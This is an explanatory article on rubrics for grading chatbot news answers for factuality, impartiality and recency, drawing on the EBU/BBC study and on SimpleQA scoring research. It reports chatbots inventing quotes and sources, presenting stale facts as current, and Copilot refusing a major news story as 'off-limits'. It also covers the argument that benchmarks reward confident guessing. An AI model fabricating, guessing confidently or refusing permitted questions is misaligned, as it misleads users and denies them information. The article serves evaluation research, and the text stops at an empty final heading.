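# Rubrics for Judging Whether Language Model Answers Are Factual, Impartial and Up to Date

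## What a scoring rubric is, and what the three dimensions mean

A scoring rubric is a written set of criteria that a person or a program uses to grade a piece of work. Each criterion has a scale and rules for assigning scores. Rubrics come from education, where teachers use them to mark essays and exam answers. AI researchers now also use them to grade large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news or public policy needs the reply to be true, to take no side in a live dispute and to be up to date. These three dimensions are called factuality, impartiality and recency.

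*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC, is one of the largest studies to apply a rubric to news answers. In it, 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, or 81% if lesser issues are included. The two figures differ only in how serious an issue must be for an answer to count as faulty.

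### What a grader works from

To grade an answer, the grader needs to know the question, the date it was asked and the evidence available on that date. For example, the correct answer to "Who is the Pope?" was different in March 2025 and June 2025. The EBU testers typed each question into a new chat, then saved the reply with its links and the date. The journalists judged each reply by the facts of that day, so that a chatbot would not lose marks over facts that changed later.

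Bristol Community College's *Rubric Design Guide* follows the education researcher W. James Popham in dividing a rubric into three parts: criteria, definitions of quality and a scoring strategy. A criterion is one question that the grader answers about the reply, such as the EBU journalists' "How factually accurate is this response?" The scale is the set of permitted marks, which for the journalists were no issues, some issues, significant issues or don't know. The scoring rules tie each mark to something the grader can look for. For example, an inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and minor if it would not. Further rules set how the marks on separate criteria combine, sometimes with weights. The 45% figure came from a simple rule that counted any reply with a significant issue on at least one criterion.

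Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguish three kinds of scale in *Autorubric*, a software framework for grading by rubric: binary (met or unmet), ordinal (ordered levels, like the EBU's) and nominal (unordered labels). Their software also accepts a "cannot assess" verdict, so the grader doesn't have to guess when an answer contains too little to judge.

Rubrics also differ in how finely they divide the assessment. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which have one overall mark, from analytic rubrics, which have a separate mark for each dimension, and atomic rubrics, which have only yes-or-no items. In *Appropriate Criteria* (2018), a review of rubrics in higher education, Brookhart holds that a true rubric describes levels of performance and that a checklist is therefore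 not a rubric, but the AI literature uses the word for both. A holistic mark is close to useless for the three dimensions here, because a 6 out of 10 doesn't show whether the answer was false, slanted or out of date.

The grader can be a person, a fixed program or another language model (a model grader). *RubricHub* (2026) uses fixed rules to check things like word count and a language model to judge things like tone. Many evaluations also give the grader a dated reference answer, prepared in advance, for comparison. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, prepared benchmark answers to 22 questions and used them to mark several chatbots' repeated replies by hand.

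A gold set is a collection of answers with agreed expert grades, used to check the graders themselves. Rao and Callison-Burch used a set of 1,240 chemistry exam answers that humans had already graded. On 819 decisions held back for testing, their model grader matched the human verdict 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after they showed it five graded examples.

### Factuality, impartiality and recency

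Factuality is how far the claims in an answer agree with the best evidence. Each claim is judged separately, so an answer can be mostly factual. Misstating the scope of a real fact is as much a factual error as inventing one. In one example from EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of chatbot errors, ChatGPT told a BBC tester that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in the UK and Europe, when seven was the figure for the UK alone.

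Impartiality means presenting a contested question without favouring a side through wording, selection, attribution or refusal. A question is contested when informed people disagree about it, either because their values differ or because the evidence is unsettled. When Czech Radio's testers asked Copilot what China exports, it drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views but reported only one of them. Every sentence of such an answer could be true, so a grader who checks only whether each claim is true will miss the fault.

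Recency is how far an answer reflects the facts as they stand on the day of the question. In May 2025 ChatGPT told testers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Pope Francis was the current leader of the Catholic Church, although Francis had died and Leo XIV was Pope. This answer was stale because it presented as current something that was no longer true. Recency doesn't always require new sources, since a ten-year-old page is good enough evidence of where somebody was born.

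Not all evaluators divide the dimensions this way, and their scores are hard to compare without checking how each defines its criteria. The EBU counts out-of-date statements under accuracy. Full Fact scores them under a separate criterion, timeliness, which also covers whether a chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be out of date, and it puts balance under "civic responsibility". *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, a Media and Journalism Research Center study in 15 countries, had experts score neutrality and balance separately, alongside factuality and tone. Keeping recency separate from factuality seems worthwhile, since outdated and invented claims have different causes and developers would fix them differently.

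### True to the world, or true to the source

Many evaluations that appear to measure factuality in fact measure faithfulness, which is how far an answer agrees with a source that the model was given or cites, whether or not that source is right. The two can be measured in almost the same way. In *Listen to the Context* (2025), a study of answers to climate questions, a language model splits each answer into small claims, and the score is the percentage of claims that the evidence supports. The evidence is the text supplied with the question when measuring faithfulness, and comes from a wider knowledge base when measuring factuality. A factuality score of this kind can therefore be no more reliable than the knowledge base. *Listen to the Context* assumes that its knowledge base contains the relevant knowledge of the world.

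An answer can be faithful to its source but false. Copilot told testers at the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members, accurately citing a CBC story from 2023. But Sweden had joined in 2024, and the alliance had 32 members. *SCOPE* (2025) points out that a model can also write something true that distorts its source or adds to it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying the regulator rejected the vaccine would be unfaithful and false, while one that correctly named the manufacturer, when the article did not, would be unfaithful but true.

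The two tests can also differ in strictness. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its model grader to count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it, and to mark the sentence down when in doubt. By contrast, *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) counts text as highly factual if it does not conflict with established knowledge, so a claim that nobody can check passes. For example, Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without a source, and the CBC journalist who graded the answer noted that public information on the family amounts to rumour and speculation. No established fact contradicts the names, but that is not a reason to believe them. For news, it is therefore safer to define factuality as agreement with evidence than as absence of conflict with established knowledge.

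### Impartiality is not silence

A chatbot that refuses to answer should not get full marks for impartiality just because it wrote nothing that takes a side. Copilot refused to tell testers at Norway's NRK about the "Frosta case", in which a rural doctor was accused of abusing patients, because the topic was "off-limits", even though it was one of the biggest news stories in the country. The EBU treats refusal as an operational fault, separate from its criteria for opinion and context, and left refusals out of the graded set.

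How much this matters depends on the chatbot and the year. According to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, before the British election of July 2024 Gemini often declined to answer election questions that ChatGPT-4o generally answered. A year later, chatbots refused only 17 of the EBU testers' 3,113 questions, about 0.5%, compared with 3% in an earlier BBC round. Refusals can still be biased if they are selective. A chatbot that discusses one party's scandals but declines to discuss the other's favours a side, though no single reply would reveal this.

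An empty answer is harder to catch than a refusal. A chatbot that replies only that the subject is complex and opinions differ favours nobody, but it also tells the user nothing new. A rubric that scored impartiality without also scoring content would reward the vaguest chatbot. The EBU rubric deals with this through its context criterion, under which the journalist judges whether the answer's facts and perspectives are enough for a non-expert to understand it.

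### "Due" impartiality, and what broadcasters mean by it

Journalists worked with all three ideas long before chatbots existed. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, requires broadcasters to report news "with due accuracy" and present it "with due impartiality" in Section Five of its Broadcasting Code. Ofcom defines impartiality as favouring no side, and "due" means that broadcasters need only as much impartiality as suits the topic and the kind of programme.

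The word "due" means that a broadcaster need not give every view equal time, and that the balance required depends on the subject. A fair programme about the right level of income tax would set out the competing positions at some length. A programme about whether the Earth is round would not seek out an opposing view, because treating the two sides as equals would be false balance. On major controversies, Ofcom asks for "an appropriately wide range of significant views", each given due weight, and forbids misrepresenting views or facts.

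The idea of due impartiality has changed little in decades. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* required the regulator's code to make clear that due impartiality does not mean "absolute neutrality on every issue" or detachment from fundamental democratic principles. In a 2023 letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom denied that the rule was "a mathematical construct". The BBC's current editorial guidelines, in force since September 2025, likewise base impartiality on "good judgement" instead of a "mathematical formula" and add that it does not rule out objective judgements, according to *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* in the trade magazine Broadcast.

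The word "due" also qualifies accuracy. Channel 4's *Due impartiality* explains that a report may omit details as long as the omission does not make the story less accurate. This is useful for grading short answers, which leave out most details.

Ofcom's rules apply to television and radio, not chatbots, so borrowing from them has limits. Except on major controversies, they let a broadcaster achieve balance over a series of programmes, but a chatbot's user may read only one answer. "Good judgement" is also hard to use in a rubric, because two sensible graders can disagree about what is due. The rubric's writer therefore has to decide, for each question, which views are significant and how much weight each deserves on the evidence.

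The broadcasting standard closest to recency is the duty to correct mistakes. Ofcom expects broadcasters to acknowledge and correct significant mistakes quickly, and the American public broadcaster PBS tells producers to do so in a way that is abundantly clear to the audience. But this duty applies to material that was wrong when it was published. The 2023 story on NATO needed no correction because it was right at the time, and its date showed readers how old it was. Copilot introduced the error by repeating the old number in the present tense in a new answer. It made the same mistake with a BBC health page from 2006, which it used to report that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so its maker cannot defend outdated information, as a newspaper can defend an archived story, by saying it was true when written.

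### Precision, recall and F1

Graders who count claims usually report the result with three measures from statistics. Precision is the share of what an answer contains that is correct. Recall is the share of what it ought to contain that is actually there. Let $TP$ (true positives) be the correct and relevant claims in the answer, $FP$ (false positives) the incorrect ones, and $FN$ (false negatives) the facts that belong in the answer and are missing. Then

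$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

F1 combines them in a single number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a reference answer lists 12 facts, and a chatbot makes 8 claims, of which 6 are correct and match 6 of the 12. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, recall is 6/12, or 0.5, and F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.6. Now suppose a second chatbot makes only one claim, which is correct. Its precision is 1, its recall is 1/12, and its F1 is about 0.15, whereas an ordinary average of precision and recall would be about 0.54. The harmonic mean stays near the lower number, so a chatbot cannot get a good F1 by saying very little. The percentage of supported claims in *Listen to the Context* is a precision score, so on its own it does not penalize a chatbot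 for saying very little.

The same measures can be applied to graders by counting the faults a grader flags instead of the claims an answer makes. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash judge the length of chatbot replies, its recall was 0.70 for replies that were too brief and 0.14 for replies that were too wordy, which means it missed about six in seven of the wordy ones.

Reliability is how consistently a rubric gives the same answer the same grade across graders and repeated runs, and agreement statistics measure it. Validity is how well a score measures what its makers say it measures. A rubric can be reliable without being valid. For example, if graders all mistake a hedging tone for impartiality, they will agree with one another, but their scores will not measure impartiality.

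## How one question can score differently on each dimension

An answer can be true and balanced but out of date, or true and up to date but slanted. Suppose a town brings in a new traffic scheme, and the council counts cars twice afterwards. Traffic is 12% below its old level in March but only 4% below in August. Local traders report lost sales, and residents report cleaner air. In September somebody asks four chatbots, "Is the town's new traffic scheme working?"

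- Answer A gives the 12% fall as the current figure and reports the views of both traders and residents.
- Answer B gives the 4% fall but reports only the traders' view.
- Answer C reports both views but misreports the August figure as 14%.
- Answer D gives the 4% fall and both views.

A grader scores each answer on each dimension, from 0 for a serious fault to 2 for no fault.

| Answer | Factuality | Impartiality | Recency |
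|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The counts alone can't show whether the scheme is working, because traders and residents care about different effects, so B loses its marks for impartiality even though everything in it is true. C gets the number wrong but keeps its marks for recency because it uses the latest count. A, B and C each total 4 out of 6, so an average would hide what is wrong with each answer.

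A gets full marks for factuality and C gets none, even though people who read either answer would form nearly the same false belief, that traffic is now down by more than a tenth. Whether these scores are right depends on how the rubric treats outdated claims.

### Whether an outdated claim is also a false one

Evaluators can follow either of two conventions. Under what might be called the answer-day convention, a claim must be true on the day the user asks. Outdated claims therefore count as inaccurate, and A fails factuality. Under the own-date convention, a claim must be true as of the date it comes from. Traffic was down 12% in March, so A passes factuality and loses marks for recency instead.

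The answer-day convention is closer to ordinary speech, since people wouldn't call "Francis is the Pope" true in May 2025. It is also the only safe choice for a rubric with no recency score, because A would otherwise get full marks.

If a rubric uses the answer-day convention and also scores recency, it counts A's mistake twice. A then scores 0, 2 and 0, a total of 2, while B and C stay on 4, even though each answer contains one mistake. Dropping the recency score would fix this, but A and C would then have identical scores, and a developer could not tell the outdated figure from the garbled one.

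The own-date convention counts the mistake once and keeps the two kinds of error separate, but it makes more work for the grader, who has to find out whether the 12% figure was ever true, and when. If no count ever showed 12%, the claim is false. An answer that says "the August count showed a 12% fall" is false under either convention because it gives the wrong date for the figure. Both conventions would accept "in March, traffic was down 12%" as true. That answer still misses the newer count, but it dates the figure, so a recency score of 1 seems fair.

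Publishing an own-date factuality score by itself is also risky. A chatbot that answered every question about today's office-holders with the names of those from 2023 could score 100%. So the own-date convention makes sense only if the recency score appears next to the factuality score. For a rubric that scores all three dimensions, as this example does, the own-date convention is the better choice. Full Fact's rubric has a separate timeliness criterion, so it could use this convention.

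Another option is to record time as a property of the question. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), an evaluation of how leading models handle news, labels its prompts by whether they concern historical events or current debates, on the grounds that models are most likely to hallucinate while the facts are still changing. Its factual accuracy criterion measures only whether the checkable claims are correct. Combining the labels with these scores can show that a model does worse on current debates, but not whether a particular wrong answer was outdated or made up.

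### Outdated answers in the EBU toolkit

The toolkit that the EBU and the BBC published with their study follows the answer-day convention. It lists 38 "failure modes" under seven headings: accuracy, direct quotes, context, opinion and fact, editorialization, sourcing, and operational issues. Outdated statements fall under accuracy (1.3), and sources too old to answer the question fall under sourcing (6.5). The EBU notes that failure modes can overlap.

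The two can occur together or apart:

- Copilot's claim about a current bird flu vaccine trial was outdated, and so was the 2006 page that it cited.
- ChatGPT's claim that Francis was still Pope was outdated, but according to the EBU the correct information was in the source that ChatGPT cited.
- When the Italian broadcaster Rai asked what NATO does, Copilot cited a 2014 article and a 2022 video about the alliance's first meeting after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Rai's objection was to the age of the sources and the missing context, and the EBU lists the case under sourcing.

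The EBU classes some stale answers under yet another failure mode. In June 2025 Copilot told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that two NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February", when they were already back. The EBU calls this a chronology error (failure mode 1.4), though it is as clearly stale as the answer about the Pope. Counting stale answers with the toolkit would therefore mean collecting them from several failure modes and removing the duplicates.

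In the traffic example, A would fail accuracy under 1.3, and would also fail sourcing under 6.5 if it linked to a page about the March count. C would fail accuracy under 1.2, lack of fidelity to sources. B would fail context under 3.2, the omission of a significant viewpoint, which also includes false balance.

This is a sensible way to organize a list of problems for developers to fix, which is how the EBU presents it. It works less well as a scoring sheet for the three dimensions, because the same error can fall under two headings and a single heading can include different kinds of error.

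### How the EBU and BBC ran their study

The examples in the toolkit come from the study, published in October 2025. The 22 broadcasters worked in 18 countries and 14 languages, and each put the same 30 core questions to the four assistants. Finland's Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of answers and a possible total of 2,760 answers. The total fell to 2,709 after excluding refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to grade. Some broadcasters added questions about local news, but the EBU left those out of its main figures.

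The core questions came from real searches by the public. From a longlist, the EBU chose the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered, so that the assistants would have material to draw on. It didn't consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants. Because it was coordinating so many broadcasters, the EBU had to choose the questions well in advance, so they were less likely to cover stories that were still breaking when the testers asked. Assistants are known to struggle with such stories, so the study may understate how often they give outdated answers to people following the news.

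Testers collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They began each question with a request to use their own broadcaster's sources where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The journalists then graded the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

- accuracy, with a separate question about direct quotes
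- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims
- whether the answer makes clear what is opinion and what is fact
- editorialization, meaning whether the answer adds a point of view that a reader could attribute to the broadcaster
- context, the criterion that marks down empty answers

Each criterion used the three-level scale described earlier. Graders judged each answer by the facts on the day it was written, which fits the answer-day convention. Suppose that in July, before the August count, an assistant had reported the 12% fall, and a journalist had graded the answer in September. It would have passed, but the same answer written in September would have failed.

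Each broadcaster's project team then checked that every significant issue was supported by evidence and correctly classified, and the central team checked again. Except for sourcing, which the teams checked separately, this process was better at removing false alarms than at finding faults a journalist had missed. The EBU does not report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

### Results by criterion and by assistant

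Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The table shows the percentage of answers with a significant issue. The rows for facts, opinion, quotes and editorialization are based on counts in the EBU's appendix, with percentages rounded to whole numbers. The figure for facts is a little lower than the 20% for accuracy because accuracy also includes misquotations.

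| Criterion | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Accuracy of facts | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Opinion presented as fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Direct quotes (answers with quotes) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Editorialization (answers using the broadcaster's content) | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

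Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest serious factual errors. Its main problem was that users could not check what it wrote. It gave no link to a specific source in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made a sourcing claim that was wrong or impossible to verify, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to its work. The EBU suspects that the request to use the broadcaster's sources may have prompted some of this. If so, Gemini might do better on questions without that request. Excluding Gemini lowers the overall share of answers with a significant issue from 45% to about 34%.

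Copilot, by contrast, had the fewest serious problems with quotes and the most with context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's answers being the shortest. A shorter answer has less room for misquotes but is more likely to leave something out. Which assistant looks best therefore depends heavily on the criteria an evaluator chooses.

Many answers failed more than one criterion. The journalists recorded about 2,080 significant failures in about 1,220 faulty answers, an average of 1.7 each, counting each criterion at most once per answer. Some of these answers contained several separate mistakes. In others, a single mistake caused the answer to fail two criteria, as when an outdated source led to an outdated claim. The published totals don't distinguish between these cases. The 45% figure counts each faulty answer once, but adding the percentages for the separate criteria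 would count many answers more than once.

The study also gives no overall rate for impartiality or recency. It splits impartiality problems among opinion, editorialization and context, and context also includes missing facts unrelated to bias. The editorialization criterion covers only answers that used the broadcaster's content, so it doesn't measure how often assistants editorialize in general. The EBU calls outdated information one of the most common accuracy problems but doesn't say how many answers contained it.

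### What the different questions demanded

The EBU also ranked the core questions by how often the answers had a significant issue other than sourcing. The rates ranged from 9% to 48%. They are not directly comparable with the overall rate of 45%, which includes sourcing.

"How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in?" had the lowest rate, at 9%. The answer is one number, which organizers had settled years before and no informed person disputes, so a chatbot needs only to get the fact right. Even easy questions can produce flawed answers, though, because assistants add material that nobody asked for. When Radio-Canada asked where the tournament would take place, Copilot relied entirely on sources from FIFA, football's governing body, and called it a "historic event for global football". Whether Türkiye is in the EU also has a fixed answer, and that question had a rate of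 18%. When asked it, ChatGPT cited a nonexistent Wikipedia article about an EU policy that doesn't exist either.

"Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a rate of 40%. It asks for a judgement about Hungary's then prime minister, so a good answer has to set out the evidence and say who holds which view. Gemini instead told SVT that "critics, including SVT" thought Orbán had undermined democratic institutions, although SVT had only reported the criticism. Answers to the question also contained plain factual errors. For Germany's ZDF, Gemini quoted a description of Orbán as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" that does not appear in the source it cited. An evaluator who graded answers to this political question only for bias would have missed the apparently invented quote.

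For "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" the rate was 47%. Like the World Cup question, it asks for a number and gives people little to take sides about, but this number changed as rescuers found more bodies, and reports with earlier numbers stayed online. A chatbot has to work out which report is the latest and whether its figure is a count or a forecast. Several assistants mentioned an early estimate by the US Geological Survey of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Spain's RTVE noted that the survey's model had given that range only a 35% probability. Perplexity told Rai that the figures had not been officially confirmed, but not that they were a forecast from the immediate aftermath, so a reader could take them for a death toll even if the forecast was reported correctly.

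"Is Trump starting a trade war?" had the highest rate, 48%, and it tests all three dimensions because the tariffs kept changing, "trade war" is partly a matter of judgement, and the wording encourages a yes. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada that the trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. ChatGPT also quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling the measures a "stupid trade war", but his actual words were "It's a very stupid thing to do." ChatGPT blamed a stock market crash on the escalating tariffs, but Radio-Canada's journalist pointed to the announcement of "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April.

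Each question had about 90 graded answers, so small differences in this ranking mean little. The gap between the trade war and the earthquake, for example, is roughly one answer. The gap between 9% and 47% is much too large to be explained by a few answers. Since both questions ask for a number, it suggests that changing facts make a question much harder, though other differences between the two questions could also contribute to the gap.

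The share of answers with a significant issue also varied between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster's set had only about 120 answers. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare countries or languages, and that differences in how strictly journalists graded probably explain part of the variation.

### How far the results still apply

The study tested the free versions of the assistants in mid-2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the time the EBU published its results that October, ChatGPT had moved to a version of GPT-5. The percentages therefore describe the assistants of that period and don't measure the error rates of current chatbots.

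The BBC's data give some idea of how fast the rates can change. The share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in the later one. Serious failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and context failures from 22% to 13%, but accuracy failures fell only from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because one round had 362 answers and the other 237, the questions differed, and the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the earlier round.

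A third round would help, and the EBU said in its press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But the October 2025 figures were still the ones in use in July 2026, as in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). One obstacle is time, as journalists told the EBU that checking a single answer could take several hours.

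Newer tests measure other things. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested chatbots on BBC News stories with five-option multiple-choice questions. When the researchers let the chatbots answer in their own words for one day, accuracy fell by 16–17%, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. A multiple-choice test can show whether a chatbot picks the right fact, but not whether its written answer would leave out the residents' view, as B's did. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. That is encouraging, but refuting a known falsehood is a different task from explaining an ongoing dispute or finding the latest death toll.

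Anyone repeating the EBU study with the same 30 questions would have to look up many of the facts again. Elon Musk's birthplace would be the same, but the World Cup question refers to a future tournament and would need a new tense once that tournament is over. A good answer about Trump's tariffs depends on which tariffs are in force on the day the question is asked.

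## Scoring factuality: claims, evidence and omissions

Short answers are the easiest to check. "Where was Elon Musk born?" has one correct answer, so a grader only has to compare the model's answer with a reference answer. A reply of several paragraphs is harder to check because it may contain dozens of claims, some of which nobody can check, and may leave out something the reader needed.

### Short answers: correct, incorrect or not attempted

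In late 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that soon became a standard test. A model grader compares each answer with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions, corrected some reference answers and tightened the grading instructions. Their instructions show where the boundaries lie with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children:

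- "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" is correct, because it settles on the right names despite the hedge.
- "Malia" is incorrect, and so is "Malia, Sasha, and Susan".
- "I don't know" is not attempted. Neither is a list of possible pairs of names that never settles on one, so a chatbot can't gain by listing every guess.

An answer that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other daughter also counts as not attempted. It contains the same correct name as the one-word answer "Malia", but it isn't presented as complete.

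Rubrics need a margin of error for numerical answers. The original SimpleQA instructions required a number to match the reference to its last significant figure, so a grader marked an answer of 8,333 UN volunteers wrong when the reference was 8,282. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to each numerical reference answer. They allowed no error for small counts, about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 on the same 1,073 questions from 56.5 to 58.4. The 1.9-point gain is more than half the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 in the final results.

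Some evaluators score answers with a simple program that accepts only the wordings on a list. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a rejected answer may be valid but missing from the list, so a failed match doesn't prove that the model made anything up.

A few answers are hard to classify even with good instructions. A model was asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer was seven, but the model replied that the series never gives an exact number. Haas and colleagues classify replies like this as not attempted. That seems lenient, because if the reference is right, the reply contains a false claim about the series.

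### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because developers choose and tune them by their scores on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

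OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models. The last three rows of this table show those results scored with different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Not attempted | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
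| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher on plain accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty by deciding how sure a model should be before it answers. Call this level of confidence $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

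$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero exactly when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p > t$, so the break-even confidence is $t$. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 90% gives 9 points. With the 3-point penalty, the expected score for answering at 80% confidence is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so the model should answer. At 60% confidence it is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so the model should abstain.

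Both models in the table score below zero when each wrong answer loses 1 point, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would beat them. That comparison is a little unfair because nobody had told the models about a penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question.

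They tested the idea on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Without a stated rule, this precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With the rule stated, the precaution improved the score at every penalty they tried (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, where abstaining makes no sense, the model picked the better of its two answers instead. Without the precaution, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 even with the rule stated, which means they were overconfident.

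SimpleQA's own headline score is a compromise. It is an F1 that combines accuracy with the share of attempted questions that the model got right. If $c$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $a$ the share attempted, it simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+a}.$$

F1 is 0.30 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.24 for o4-mini, so it ranks the more careful model first, but it still encourages a lot of guessing. One more attempt raises the expected F1 whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so the break-even confidence never exceeds 50%. In the results of Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 55.9%. But Claude attempted only 35.5% of the questions, and its F1 was 28.3 against Gemini's 55.6. Any guess with more than a 14% chance of being right would have raised Claude's expected F1.

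No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, since an error matters less in a pub quiz than in a dose of medicine. Evaluators can instead publish the shares of correct, wrong and unattempted answers, so that readers can calculate a score with their own penalty.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Most researchers score long answers using a procedure that two projects made standard. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) splits a text into small claims and reports the share that a source supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) has a language model rewrite each claim to make sense on its own, then look for evidence with a search engine.

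Suppose a chatbot writes this about the traffic scheme from the previous section: "The council introduced the scheme in January. It had cut traffic by 4% by August, and most residents support it." A grader would work through five steps.

1. **Split the answer into claims.** There are three: the starting date, the fall in traffic and the residents' support.
2. **Make each claim stand alone.** "It had cut traffic by 4% by August" becomes "The town's new traffic scheme had cut traffic by 4% by August."
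3. **Search for evidence.** The grader finds the council's announcement and the August count, but no survey of residents.
4. **Label each claim.** The announcement gives February as the starting date, so the first claim is unsupported. The count supports the second. Without a survey, the third is undecidable.
5. **Count.** One claim in three has support.

The precision is therefore 1/3, or 1/2 if the grader leaves out the undecidable claim. The rubric needs a rule for such claims before grading starts. For news, it makes sense to count them against the answer, since a reader who sees "most residents support it" will assume somebody asked them. Reporting the share of undecidable claims separately also helps, because a high share may mean the search was poor.

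### Where each step goes wrong

Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. If the original sentence is "Traffic fell by 4%, but only on weekdays," a careless split produces "Traffic fell by 4%," which may be false even though the original is true. The splitter may also miss a claim. *VeriFact* (2025) extends SAFE's procedure by having language models look for incomplete and missing claims and then repair them. Its detectors found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones that human annotators had identified, and those they didn't find would still distort the score.

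Precision also depends on how finely an evaluator splits an answer into claims. "Orwell wrote *1984* and *Brave New World*" scores zero as a single claim, because Aldous Huxley wrote the second book, but one out of two as two claims. Precision figures from evaluators who split text differently are therefore not comparable.

To rewrite a claim so that it stands alone, the grader must work out what words like "it" and "they" refer to. If the chatbot had just mentioned an older scheme, the grader might attribute the 4% to the wrong scheme and then mark a true claim as unsupported.

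The search can make a true claim look unsupported or a false one look supported. It may miss a local report that would have supported the claim, or find several pages that copied the same mistake. It may also return the March count, and the grader could then approve an outdated claim. A model grader can also misread the right page.

Counting also has a weakness, because it gives every claim the same weight. If a chatbot makes four claims and one is a serious error, its precision is 0.75. Adding six true but trivial remarks, such as that the town has roads, raises its precision to 0.9 without correcting the error.

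### F1@K: rewarding answers that contain enough

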